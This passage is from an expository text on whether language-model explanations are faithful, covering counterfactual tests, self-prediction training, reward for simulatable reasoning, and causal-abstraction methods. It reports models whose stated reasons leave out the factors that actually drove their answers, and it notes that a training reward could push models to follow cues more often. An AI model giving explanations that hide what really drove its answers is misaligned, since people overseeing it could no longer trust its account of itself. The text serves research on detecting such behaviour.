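Matton and colleagues test the influence of concepts that a question already contains, so they aren't limited to factors that an experimenter thought to plant as hints. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

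To turn such comparisons into a score, they define two quantities for each concept C in a question x. The *causal effect* of C is the average, over its alternative values c′, of

D_KL( P(answer | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations, for the original and changed questions, that imply that C influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in the question. It is high when explanations cite the concepts with large effects and leave out the others.

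We can try a simplified version on network A by counting an effect as 1 if changing an input flips the decision and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor, the effects of income, debt and guarantor are 0, 1 and 1. A letter that mentions only the debt gets a correlation of 0.5, and a letter that mentions income and debt gets −0.5. For a letter that mentions all three, the correlation is undefined because the mentions don't vary.

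Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, write versions of the question with one concept changed or removed, and judge which concepts each explanation implied had influenced the answer. They collected 50 responses to each version. This gave only a rough estimate of each concept's effect, so they fitted a statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size in different questions.

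One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to answer who is generally incompetent. The table gives each concept's causal effect, followed by how often explanations cited it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, cited 100% | 0.03, cited 100% | 0.03, cited 55% |
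| The event they had signed up for | 0.04, cited 2% | 0.03, cited 0% | 0.03, cited 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, cited 2% | 0.64, cited 0% | 0.03, cited 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, which had a large effect on its answers. They always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect. When the question included the wealth information, all three models almost always answered that it couldn't be settled, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When that information was removed, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught the models to be careful when a question mentions social identity. The explanations left out a precaution that developers probably intended, rather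 than a simple prejudice.

The score also has weaknesses. GPT-3.5 gets 0.72 on this question even though its explanations almost never mention that wealth influenced its answer. Claude gets 0.45 even though none of the concepts had much effect on its answer. The score is a correlation, so it ignores the size of the effects. When all the effects are tiny, it depends on negligible differences between them, and here it also depends on information the statistical model borrows from other questions.

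Across 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical exams, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. The individual omissions are more informative than the averages. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations and always cited her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

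### Behaviour that nobody planted

Matton and colleagues still began with questions designed for an exam or a bias test. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) starts from odd things that models do in ordinary use. Its procedure has four steps.

1. They run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
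2. An investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to recognise the behaviour in any response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs 10 to 15 such experiments and writes an explanation.
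4. A judge, also a language model, rates how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the error, which fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Removing the rest of the program made little difference. Even with a comment explaining what the parameters did, 73% of responses contained the error.

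Karvonen and colleagues score models against the outcomes of individual experiments rather than the investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each *claim* states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 points and false if it shifted the rate by at most 15. They leave out anything in between, so that chance variation in 30 responses is unlikely to make a true claim count as false. The claim about renaming the parameters is true, since the rate fell by 83 points. False claims usually sound plausible, because they come from edits that the investigator thought worth testing.

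They also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, or results they couldn't reproduce. For Gemma, these filters and balancing true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining behaviours have fairly clear causes, which should make them easier to explain, but the main results were similar without the filters.

### How well models judge the claims

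Other language models can judge these claims moderately well from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues report the probability that a model rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79. Opus correctly classified about 73% of true claims and 74% of false ones.

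Giving these judges tools that read the model's activations did not help. For example, one tool's plain-language descriptions of activations often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims that Karvonen and colleagues checked. The judges could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict.

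Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour poorly. When asked whether removing a hint would change its answer, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, whether or not this was true, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B rarely answered yes. Karvonen and colleagues then trained each model on roughly 40,000 claims about its own behaviour. On new claims, both models scored within 0.03 of Opus. They also improved on the questions about hints, which were not part of their training.

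With this training, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict the other model's behaviour as well as that model learned to predict its own. The training therefore does not seem to have worked by giving the models access to their own workings, and another model given the same evidence may be able to close the small gap that Mayne and colleagues took as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. However, other researchers have found an advantage for self-prediction in tests with hints, even with the same pair of models.

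### Explanations that did not help

A person who asks a model why it did something usually doesn't have a particular edit in mind. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also asked the Qwen models open questions, such as why they had misdescribed a function, and gave the explanations to five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The simulators judged the same claims with the transcript alone and with the explanation added. The untrained models' explanations did not improve any simulator's judgments.

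After the models were trained to reproduce the investigator's reports, their explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones worse. The explanations contained confident, specific statements about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the transcript, so relying on these statements was more likely to make their predictions worse.

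A plausible reason in a model's chain of thought can mislead. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and called it a big hit in its reasoning. When the show was at the end of the list, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A simulator who believed the stated reason would have predicted that the order made no difference.

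Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations helped simulators. Their models included several from the Qwen 3 family, so the models in the August study were probably not just too weak to explain themselves. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in results comes from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used structured records with the same few named features in every case, so an explanation that cites high cholesterol is directly relevant to a patient with lower cholesterol. In an open conversation, the edit might rename a parameter or reorder a list, and most explanations won't mention either.

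The selection of cases probably matters too. Mayne and colleagues' simulators seem to have learned mostly how language models in general judge structured records, which helps little in predicting behaviour that an investigator selected because it was unexpected. The simulators in the August study also read the model's whole response before they saw an explanation, so the explanation could add less.

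Nobody has varied these conditions separately. Researchers could do so by asking the same models to explain both typical and surprising judgements about the same patient records. If the gain disappeared only for the surprising judgements, the selection of cases would be the main reason the results differ. For now, the positive result better indicates what a loan applicant can expect from a model's explanation, while a developer trying to understand a strange failure can learn more from the negative result.

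### Rewarding explanations that predict

If good explanations help a simulator, developers can train a model to write them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) do this with pairs of questions. In one version, the original question contains a cue and the changed question doesn't. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".

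The reward builds on the simulatability gain, with the chain of thought as the explanation. For a single pair of questions, the gain is 1 if the reasoning corrected the simulator, −1 if it misled the simulator, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the model more likely to produce reasoning from which the simulator predicts correctly and less likely to produce reasoning from which it doesn't. The loss for a pair of examples is

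−R · log p(good reasoning) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(bad reasoning))

where p is the probability that the model gives to the reasoning and the answer that follows it. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning corrected or misled the simulator and smaller otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model ought to rely on the cue. A model can go on deferring to Stanford professors as long as its reasoning makes this clear.

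At first a model may produce no good reasoning about a cue, so there is nothing to reinforce. Hase and Potts have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the bad reasoning to state the cue's influence. The copy tries up to ten times, stopping once the simulator predicts correctly. This works for nearly all cues and for 70–80% of the more general changes. With rewriting, training took two hours to reach a score that took more than ten hours with reinforcement learning alone. The trained model also did better on cues it had never seen.

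For cues, Hase and Potts measure the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects that a cue changed the answer, and how often it correctly recognises that a cue did not. A simulator that always assumed cues had no effect would often be right but would score 0. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of these, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected only 12% of the cases where a cue changed the answer before the model was trained. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. For another model, describing the test in a prompt raised the score by about 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

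For general changes to the question, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, this gain came from the model answering more consistently, since simulators who never saw the reasoning also improved. Accuracy did not rise on the general-knowledge questions.

The method also had little success with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four of these cues and tested it on the same four with new questions. The score rose from 53% to 57%, while for cues that favour an answer it rose from 34% to 72%. The small gain was not simply due to weak cues, since the cues against an answer had changed the untrained model's answers almost as often (18% of the time, compared with 22%). The model learned its training examples perfectly but did not apply what it had learned to new ones. Hase and Potts suspect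 this is related to the trouble language models have had with negation.

### More faithful, or better at the test

A model could improve on a cue test by learning to always say that the cue influenced its answer. Opus 4.8 did something like this in Karvonen and colleagues' study when they asked it why another model had agreed with a user's moral verdict. It always cited the user's stated opinion, so it was right only when the opinion had mattered. After Counterfactual Simulation Training, models rarely reported a cue's influence when there was none, which is good evidence that they hadn't just learned to report it every time. The improvement also carried over to new cues and to three datasets that Hase and Potts had not used in training.

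Under the causal definition, a trained model's reasoning is faithful when it correctly conveys that the model's answer would have been different without the cue. This is true whether the model knows the cue's effect through some form of introspection or has learned from examples when cues tend to change its answers.

But training may also change the behaviour the model is supposed to explain. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and says she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion, reasoned that the offence was minor and answered no. Hase and Potts write that this reasoning did not mention her opinion, but the text they print does. After training, the model argued that eating the donut was wrong, stated that it would adjust its response to agree with her, and answered no. Because the model writes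 its reasoning before its answer, it may now decide by openly deferring to her, which might not be how it decided before. The new reasoning could accurately describe the trained model but be a poor guide to why the original model answered no.

The reward also gives a model some incentive to follow cues more often. Its reasoning can correct the simulator only when the simulator would otherwise be wrong, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the answer. Hase and Potts report that values of R above 5 can make cues more influential. At 5, the rate at which cues changed answers stayed roughly constant for sufficiently large models. Anyone who uses the method has to check that the model isn't learning to follow cues more often to earn the reward.

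Another experiment suggests that the trained models depend on information about what the tester will change. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to predict which cue would appear and describe its effect in advance. It often discussed a cue that never appeared. A model can't reasonably be expected to anticipate an arbitrary cue, but readers of an explanation also have questions that the model can't anticipate, and this may be why the gains on general changes were so small.

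Faithfulness is always relative to a set of changes, and the evidence supports only the claim that this training makes models more faithful about hints that favour an answer. There is little sign that they explain themselves better in general, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on cues and training on general changes. Karvonen and colleagues' training on varied behaviour did carry over to hints, so a wider range of examples may help. But their models clearly improved only at yes-or-no judgements about edits that someone else had proposed. When the models had to identify the cause themselves, only the larger one got better at recognising when a hint had mattered, and both models' explanations still misled the strongest simulators.

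## Whether an explanation must describe the inside of the network

A simulator who predicts every output of a network can still be wrong about how the network computes them, for example by thinking that network A adds up points. Researchers disagree about whether such a mistake matters for explaining an output. Two networks that make the same decisions by different steps illustrate the disagreement.

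### Two networks for one rule

Network A approves applicants who have a high income that high debt does not cancel (h = 1), or a guarantor, or both. Network B replaces h with two inner units, u and v:

- u = 1 if I + G is at least 1, otherwise u = 0
- v = 1 if G − D is at least 0, otherwise v = 0
- approve if u + v is at least 2, otherwise refuse

Here u is 1 for anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and v is 1 for anyone with low debt or a guarantor. Network B approves an applicant only if both are 1.

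| I, D, G | h in network A | u in network B | v in network B | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0,0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0,0,1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 0,1,0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0,1,1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1,0,0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1,0,1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1,1,0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1,1,1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |

We can tell the networks apart with an *interchange intervention*, even though sending in these eight applications can't distinguish them. The intervention replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another, then lets the rest of the computation run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the input we run the *base* and the input that supplies the replacement value the *source*.

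With 1,0,1 as the base and 0,1,0 as the source, the swap in network A changes h from 1 to 0, but the guarantor alone still reaches the threshold, so the network approves. In network B, the swap changes u from 1 to 0, so u + v is only 1 and the network refuses.

The networks also differ on some inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose the bank starts entering 0.5 for a medium income and 0.5 for a guarantor who covers half of the loan. An applicant with both and with low debt has I = 0.5, D = 0 and G = 0.5. In network A, I − D is below 1, so h is 0. The sum h + G is then 0.5, and the network refuses the loan. In network B, I + G is 1 and G − D is above 0, so u and v are both 1, and the network approves the loan.

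### Inputs and outputs, or mechanism

Someone who thinks information about inputs and outputs is enough can answer both differences. The swap gave network B a guarantor together with u = 0, a combination no applicant can produce, so it doesn't bear on any applicant's question. The applicant with a medium income is just another input. The causal definition already covers f(0.5, 0, 0.5), and a complete account of f would include the networks' different answers. On this view, inner units can provide evidence about f but are not part of what explains a decision.

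One reply is that nobody has a complete account of f. Someone who had read the equations could have predicted how each network would treat the new applicant, but someone who knew only the results of the eight tests could not, because they were the same for both networks. People can test a language model on only a tiny share of its possible prompts, and knowing its internal steps might give them a basis for predicting how it would respond to the rest.

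Both arguments can be right, because one is about what an explanation has to convey and the other is about how anyone could know that it holds for untried inputs. They conflict only if someone claims that every explanation has to mention inner units, which seems too strong. "You would have been approved with a guarantor" is true and useful to a refused applicant under either network. An engineer who maintains the network also needs to know about the inner units, because faults in them can have different effects. If a fault holds h at 0, network A still approves everyone with a guarantor, but if a fault holds u at 0, network B approves nobody.

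A description of the mechanism also has to be detailed enough to answer the question. The formulas "(I and not D) or G" and "(I or G) and (G or not D)" follow the steps of networks A and B, but neither covers half a guarantor, because in ordinary logic every statement is either true or false. To predict the new decisions, we needed the sums and thresholds.

Many researchers call the study of a network's internals *mechanistic interpretability*. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in 2024 that the term has several meanings, some technical and some cultural. People may use it for any work on a model's internals, or for the work of one research community. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it explains a network through its causal mechanisms. Noticing that h is 1 for two of the five approved applicants would not be enough, but we do learn something about network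 A's mechanism from the swap that left its approval in place.

### How much of an effect passes through a unit

*Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen variable, the *mediator*. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed input and m the mediator. We write f(x; m from x′) for the output on x when we set m to the value it has on x′. Then

- total effect = f(x′) − f(x)
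- indirect effect, through m = f(x; m from x′) − f(x)
- direct effect, around m = f(x′; m from x) − f(x)

Both the indirect and the direct effect require an interchange intervention, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

Suppose the applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor finds a guarantor. Both networks change from refusal to approval. If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the effects are as follows.

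| Mediator | Total effect | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| h in network A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u in network B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v in network B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u and v together in network B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In network A, the guarantor's effect bypasses h. In network B, the whole effect passes through u and v, but changing only one of them has no effect because approval requires both. A researcher who tested network B's units one at a time would measure no indirect effect for either and might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Backup components like those McGrath and colleagues found cause a similar problem by hiding part of what an overwritten layer normally contributes.

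Mediation analysis can locate the units that an effect passes through, but it doesn't show what those units stand for or how the network combines them.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Researchers can use *causal abstraction* to test a complete hypothesis about the steps a network carries out. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm has the same results as making the corresponding interventions on the network. In practice, researchers test this with interchange interventions.

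1. They write the algorithm as a small structural causal model. For the loan rule, it might first compute H, whether the applicant has a high income and low debt, and then approve if H or G is true.
2. They assign each variable of the algorithm to a place in the network, for example H to the unit h.
3. They choose a base and a source, replace H in the algorithm with its value on the source, and record the algorithm's output.
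4. They make the corresponding swap in the network and record the network's output.
5. They repeat this for many pairs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree.

The loan example has eight possible bases and eight possible sources, which makes 64 pairs. The table shows how well the hypothesis does when we assign H to different units.

| Unit that is supposed to carry H | Agreement on all 64 pairs | Agreement on the 12 pairs where the swap changes the algorithm's output |
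|---|---|---|
| h in network A | 64 | 12 |
| u in network B | 44 | 4 |
| An idle unit that feeds into nothing | 52 | 0 |

The unit u has an accuracy of 44 out of 64, or 69%, which is worse than the 81% an idle unit would score. An idle unit would score this high because replacing H usually makes no difference to the algorithm's output. To interpret an accuracy figure, we therefore need to know what a useless unit would have scored on the same pairs.

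In trained networks, a variable rarely corresponds to a single unit. Geiger and other co-authors studied a network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues recount that no set of units matched these two intermediate results, but a match appeared once the researchers rotated the activations of a layer.

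Suppose a layer has two units, and we plot one unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes both units. We can then swap one new coordinate between base and source and convert the result back into ordinary activations. The reversible function that converts activations into new coordinates is an *alignment map*. *Distributed alignment search* finds a map by training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm specifies. Because the map is trained to produce these outputs, researchers have to measure its accuracy on base–source pairs that they did not use in the search.

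### Many explanations of one small network

If these tests always singled out one explanation, a perfect score would show how a network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks whether they do, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

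One way to explain such a network is to find a *circuit*, a part that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then work out which logical operation each remaining unit could represent. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Another way is to start from an algorithm and look for places in the network where it passes the interchange test. The team tried only two algorithms, both of which passed, and found 159 assignments with perfect accuracy.

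Redundant parts are one reason a network can have several circuits. Suppose network A had a second copy of h, called h′, and approved applicants when h + h′ + G is at least 1. We could remove either copy without changing any of the eight decisions, so there would be two perfect circuits. The interchange test is stricter, since we have to swap both copies to pass it. With 1,0,0 as the base and 0,1,0 as the source, swapping h alone leaves h′ at 1, so the loan is still approved when it should be refused under the algorithm. In the XOR network, 159 explanations still passed this stricter test.

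Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different units, so the figure of 45,543 overstates how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm. The example also provides few tests that could expose a wrong explanation, because XOR has only four different inputs, apart from a little random noise, and therefore only 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

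Larger networks had even more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

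These are toy networks, and a language model has to do far more with its units. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not affect language models, but they think anyone who believes this should show why it would disappear.

### Any algorithm in any network

An alignment map can also be so flexible that the test becomes worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, if nothing limits the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

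- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

Roughly, the proof works because a swap combines part of the source's activations with the rest of the base's. Most of these combinations never occur when the network runs normally, so its normal behaviour doesn't restrict where the map may send them. Since the activations still contain full information about the inputs, a sufficiently complicated map can send each combination to activations that produce the output the algorithm specifies. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result. Sutter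 and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

Network B fails the second condition, because its inner units are both 1 for the applicants 1,0,0 and 1,0,1. If we replace H with its value on 0,1,0, the algorithm refuses the first of these applicants and approves the second. No map of u and v could produce both results, because the two swaps start from the same activations and use the same source. Language models probably meet the second condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely give different inputs different activations when their weights are random and the computer stores numbers with unlimited precision.

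Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They tried to match this algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million had learned the task.

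With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because they don't solve the task, so this result suggests that the problem extends beyond the conditions of the proof. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

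Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that loose definitions of "implementing a computation" make the notion trivial. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the required maps are complex, and write that even powerful networks could not learn them. That is true of only one of the algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried, which copies the first of four objects and stayed at about 50%. Networks could learn the maps for the others.

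Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between the two is contrived, because the map still lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they don't think every such claim explains much. This seems a reasonable use of "implements", but it means a perfect interchange score cannot by itself support the claim that an explanation is faithful.

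### Simpler maps

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear maps, including rotations, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) is a recent example. This restriction is partly justified because later layers can easily use information that earlier layers store linearly. But there is evidence that networks also store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

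Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose network A has an extra unit, z, which is 1 for applications that arrive on a Monday and feeds into nothing. We can describe h and z by two new coordinates:

- p = z
- q = h − z

This map is linear and reversible, because h = p + q. For an applicant without a guarantor who applied on a Tuesday, h, p and q are all 0, and the network refuses. If we swap in p from a Monday application and leave q alone, h becomes 1 + 0 = 1, and the network approves. But setting z to 1 directly and leaving h alone changes nothing. The swap makes the day of the week seem to control the decision because the map connects z, which only records something, to h, which affects the output.

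In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues call such a connection a *parasite feature* and report examples in real language models. In one test, they searched Pythia-1B for a variable that would make the model follow "the man" with "is" and "the woman" with "are". No competent model of English uses gender this way, yet a slightly extended rotation made gender appear to control the verb.

Their other test is more worrying, because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the right column to the left. If Llama 3.1 8B has an internal variable for the carried one, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. The extended maps found one that controlled the answers well, but when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the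 map used, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

The model therefore hardly needed those dimensions for addition. Sutter and colleagues note that other components might have compensated for the loss, so the test isn't conclusive. The model may also represent the carried one in some non-linear form. But the result shows why, even after a successful swap, we need to check whether the network relies on the same activations when nobody intervenes.

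### New kinds of input

Sutter and Minder's group also tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in the sentences used to find the maps, and accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a variable that the model uses for any pair of people. Tests on new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this, because the non-linear maps had done well on those.

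For Geiger and colleagues, the main reason to want an algorithm is to predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by first judging each pair as same or different, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), who used variables located with linear maps to help predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods failed. A variant might give prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

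The mechanisms of networks A and B were useful in the same way. Knowing the sums and thresholds helped predict the output for half a guarantor, when knowing the eight decisions had not. On this view, a claim about the inside of a network belongs in an explanation if it improves predictions about changed inputs, as the causal definition requires. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that how a network learns will matter for predicting what it will do after more training.

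When a map fails on new inputs, though, the reason can be unclear. If it works for some names but not others, the model may lack the proposed variable, or the variable may be there but the map was fitted on too few examples to find it.

### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether we need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network could likewise use any explanation that works.

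This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on everything the user cares about. For the eight original applicants, it makes no difference whether we think of the bank's model as network A or network B, but it does once the bank accepts partial guarantors. But people often don't know in advance which differences will matter.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar objection to judging interpretability only by success on practical test tasks. Success on a test task supports a prediction about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. In their view, the evidence can leave a set of several explanations, as long as they all agree on the question at hand. Networks A and B belong to the same set for the decision about 1,1,0, but not for the applicant with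 half a guarantor.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to match claims about a network's internals with the evidence for them. The lowest rung covers which things occur together, the middle rung covers what happens when we change something, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a user gets around its training with a specially designed prompt, called a *jailbreak*.

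| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | We can read off refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the intervention will work on new jailbreaks |
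| For one jailbroken prompt, a particular change to the activations would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without specially controlled data, but we can check some of them directly in a network with fixed weights. If we have the prompt, the weights and any random numbers, we can run the model again with one activation changed and see whether it would have refused. It is harder to check a counterfactual about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. For that we need to know which activations carry the concept, and the results about alignment maps show how easily we can be wrong about this.

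A counterfactual about a unit can also be true without supporting the claim that people draw from it. If changing a group of units changes an output, the group is enough to control the output, but other groups might be too, and the network might not need this one. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether restoring a component brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting the component stops it. They apply the same caution to *steering*, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's activations to make it, for instance, more polite. Steering shows that the pattern can control politeness, but not that the model normally uses the pattern to represent politeness, because the pattern may mix several concepts or act through a route that the model doesn't otherwise use.

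Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models to see how often the claims went further than their evidence. Readers could take about half of them to mean something stronger than the method supported. For instance, authors often wrote that a component "encodes" something, or that they had found "the" circuit for a behaviour, when they had shown only that an intervention changed the output. Joshi and colleagues call these gaps potential because such verbs may just be a convention of the field, and they don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. More cautious wording would often be enough. Authors could write, for example, that disabling certain units made the model refuse less often on the prompts they tested, rather than that they had found the refusal circuit.
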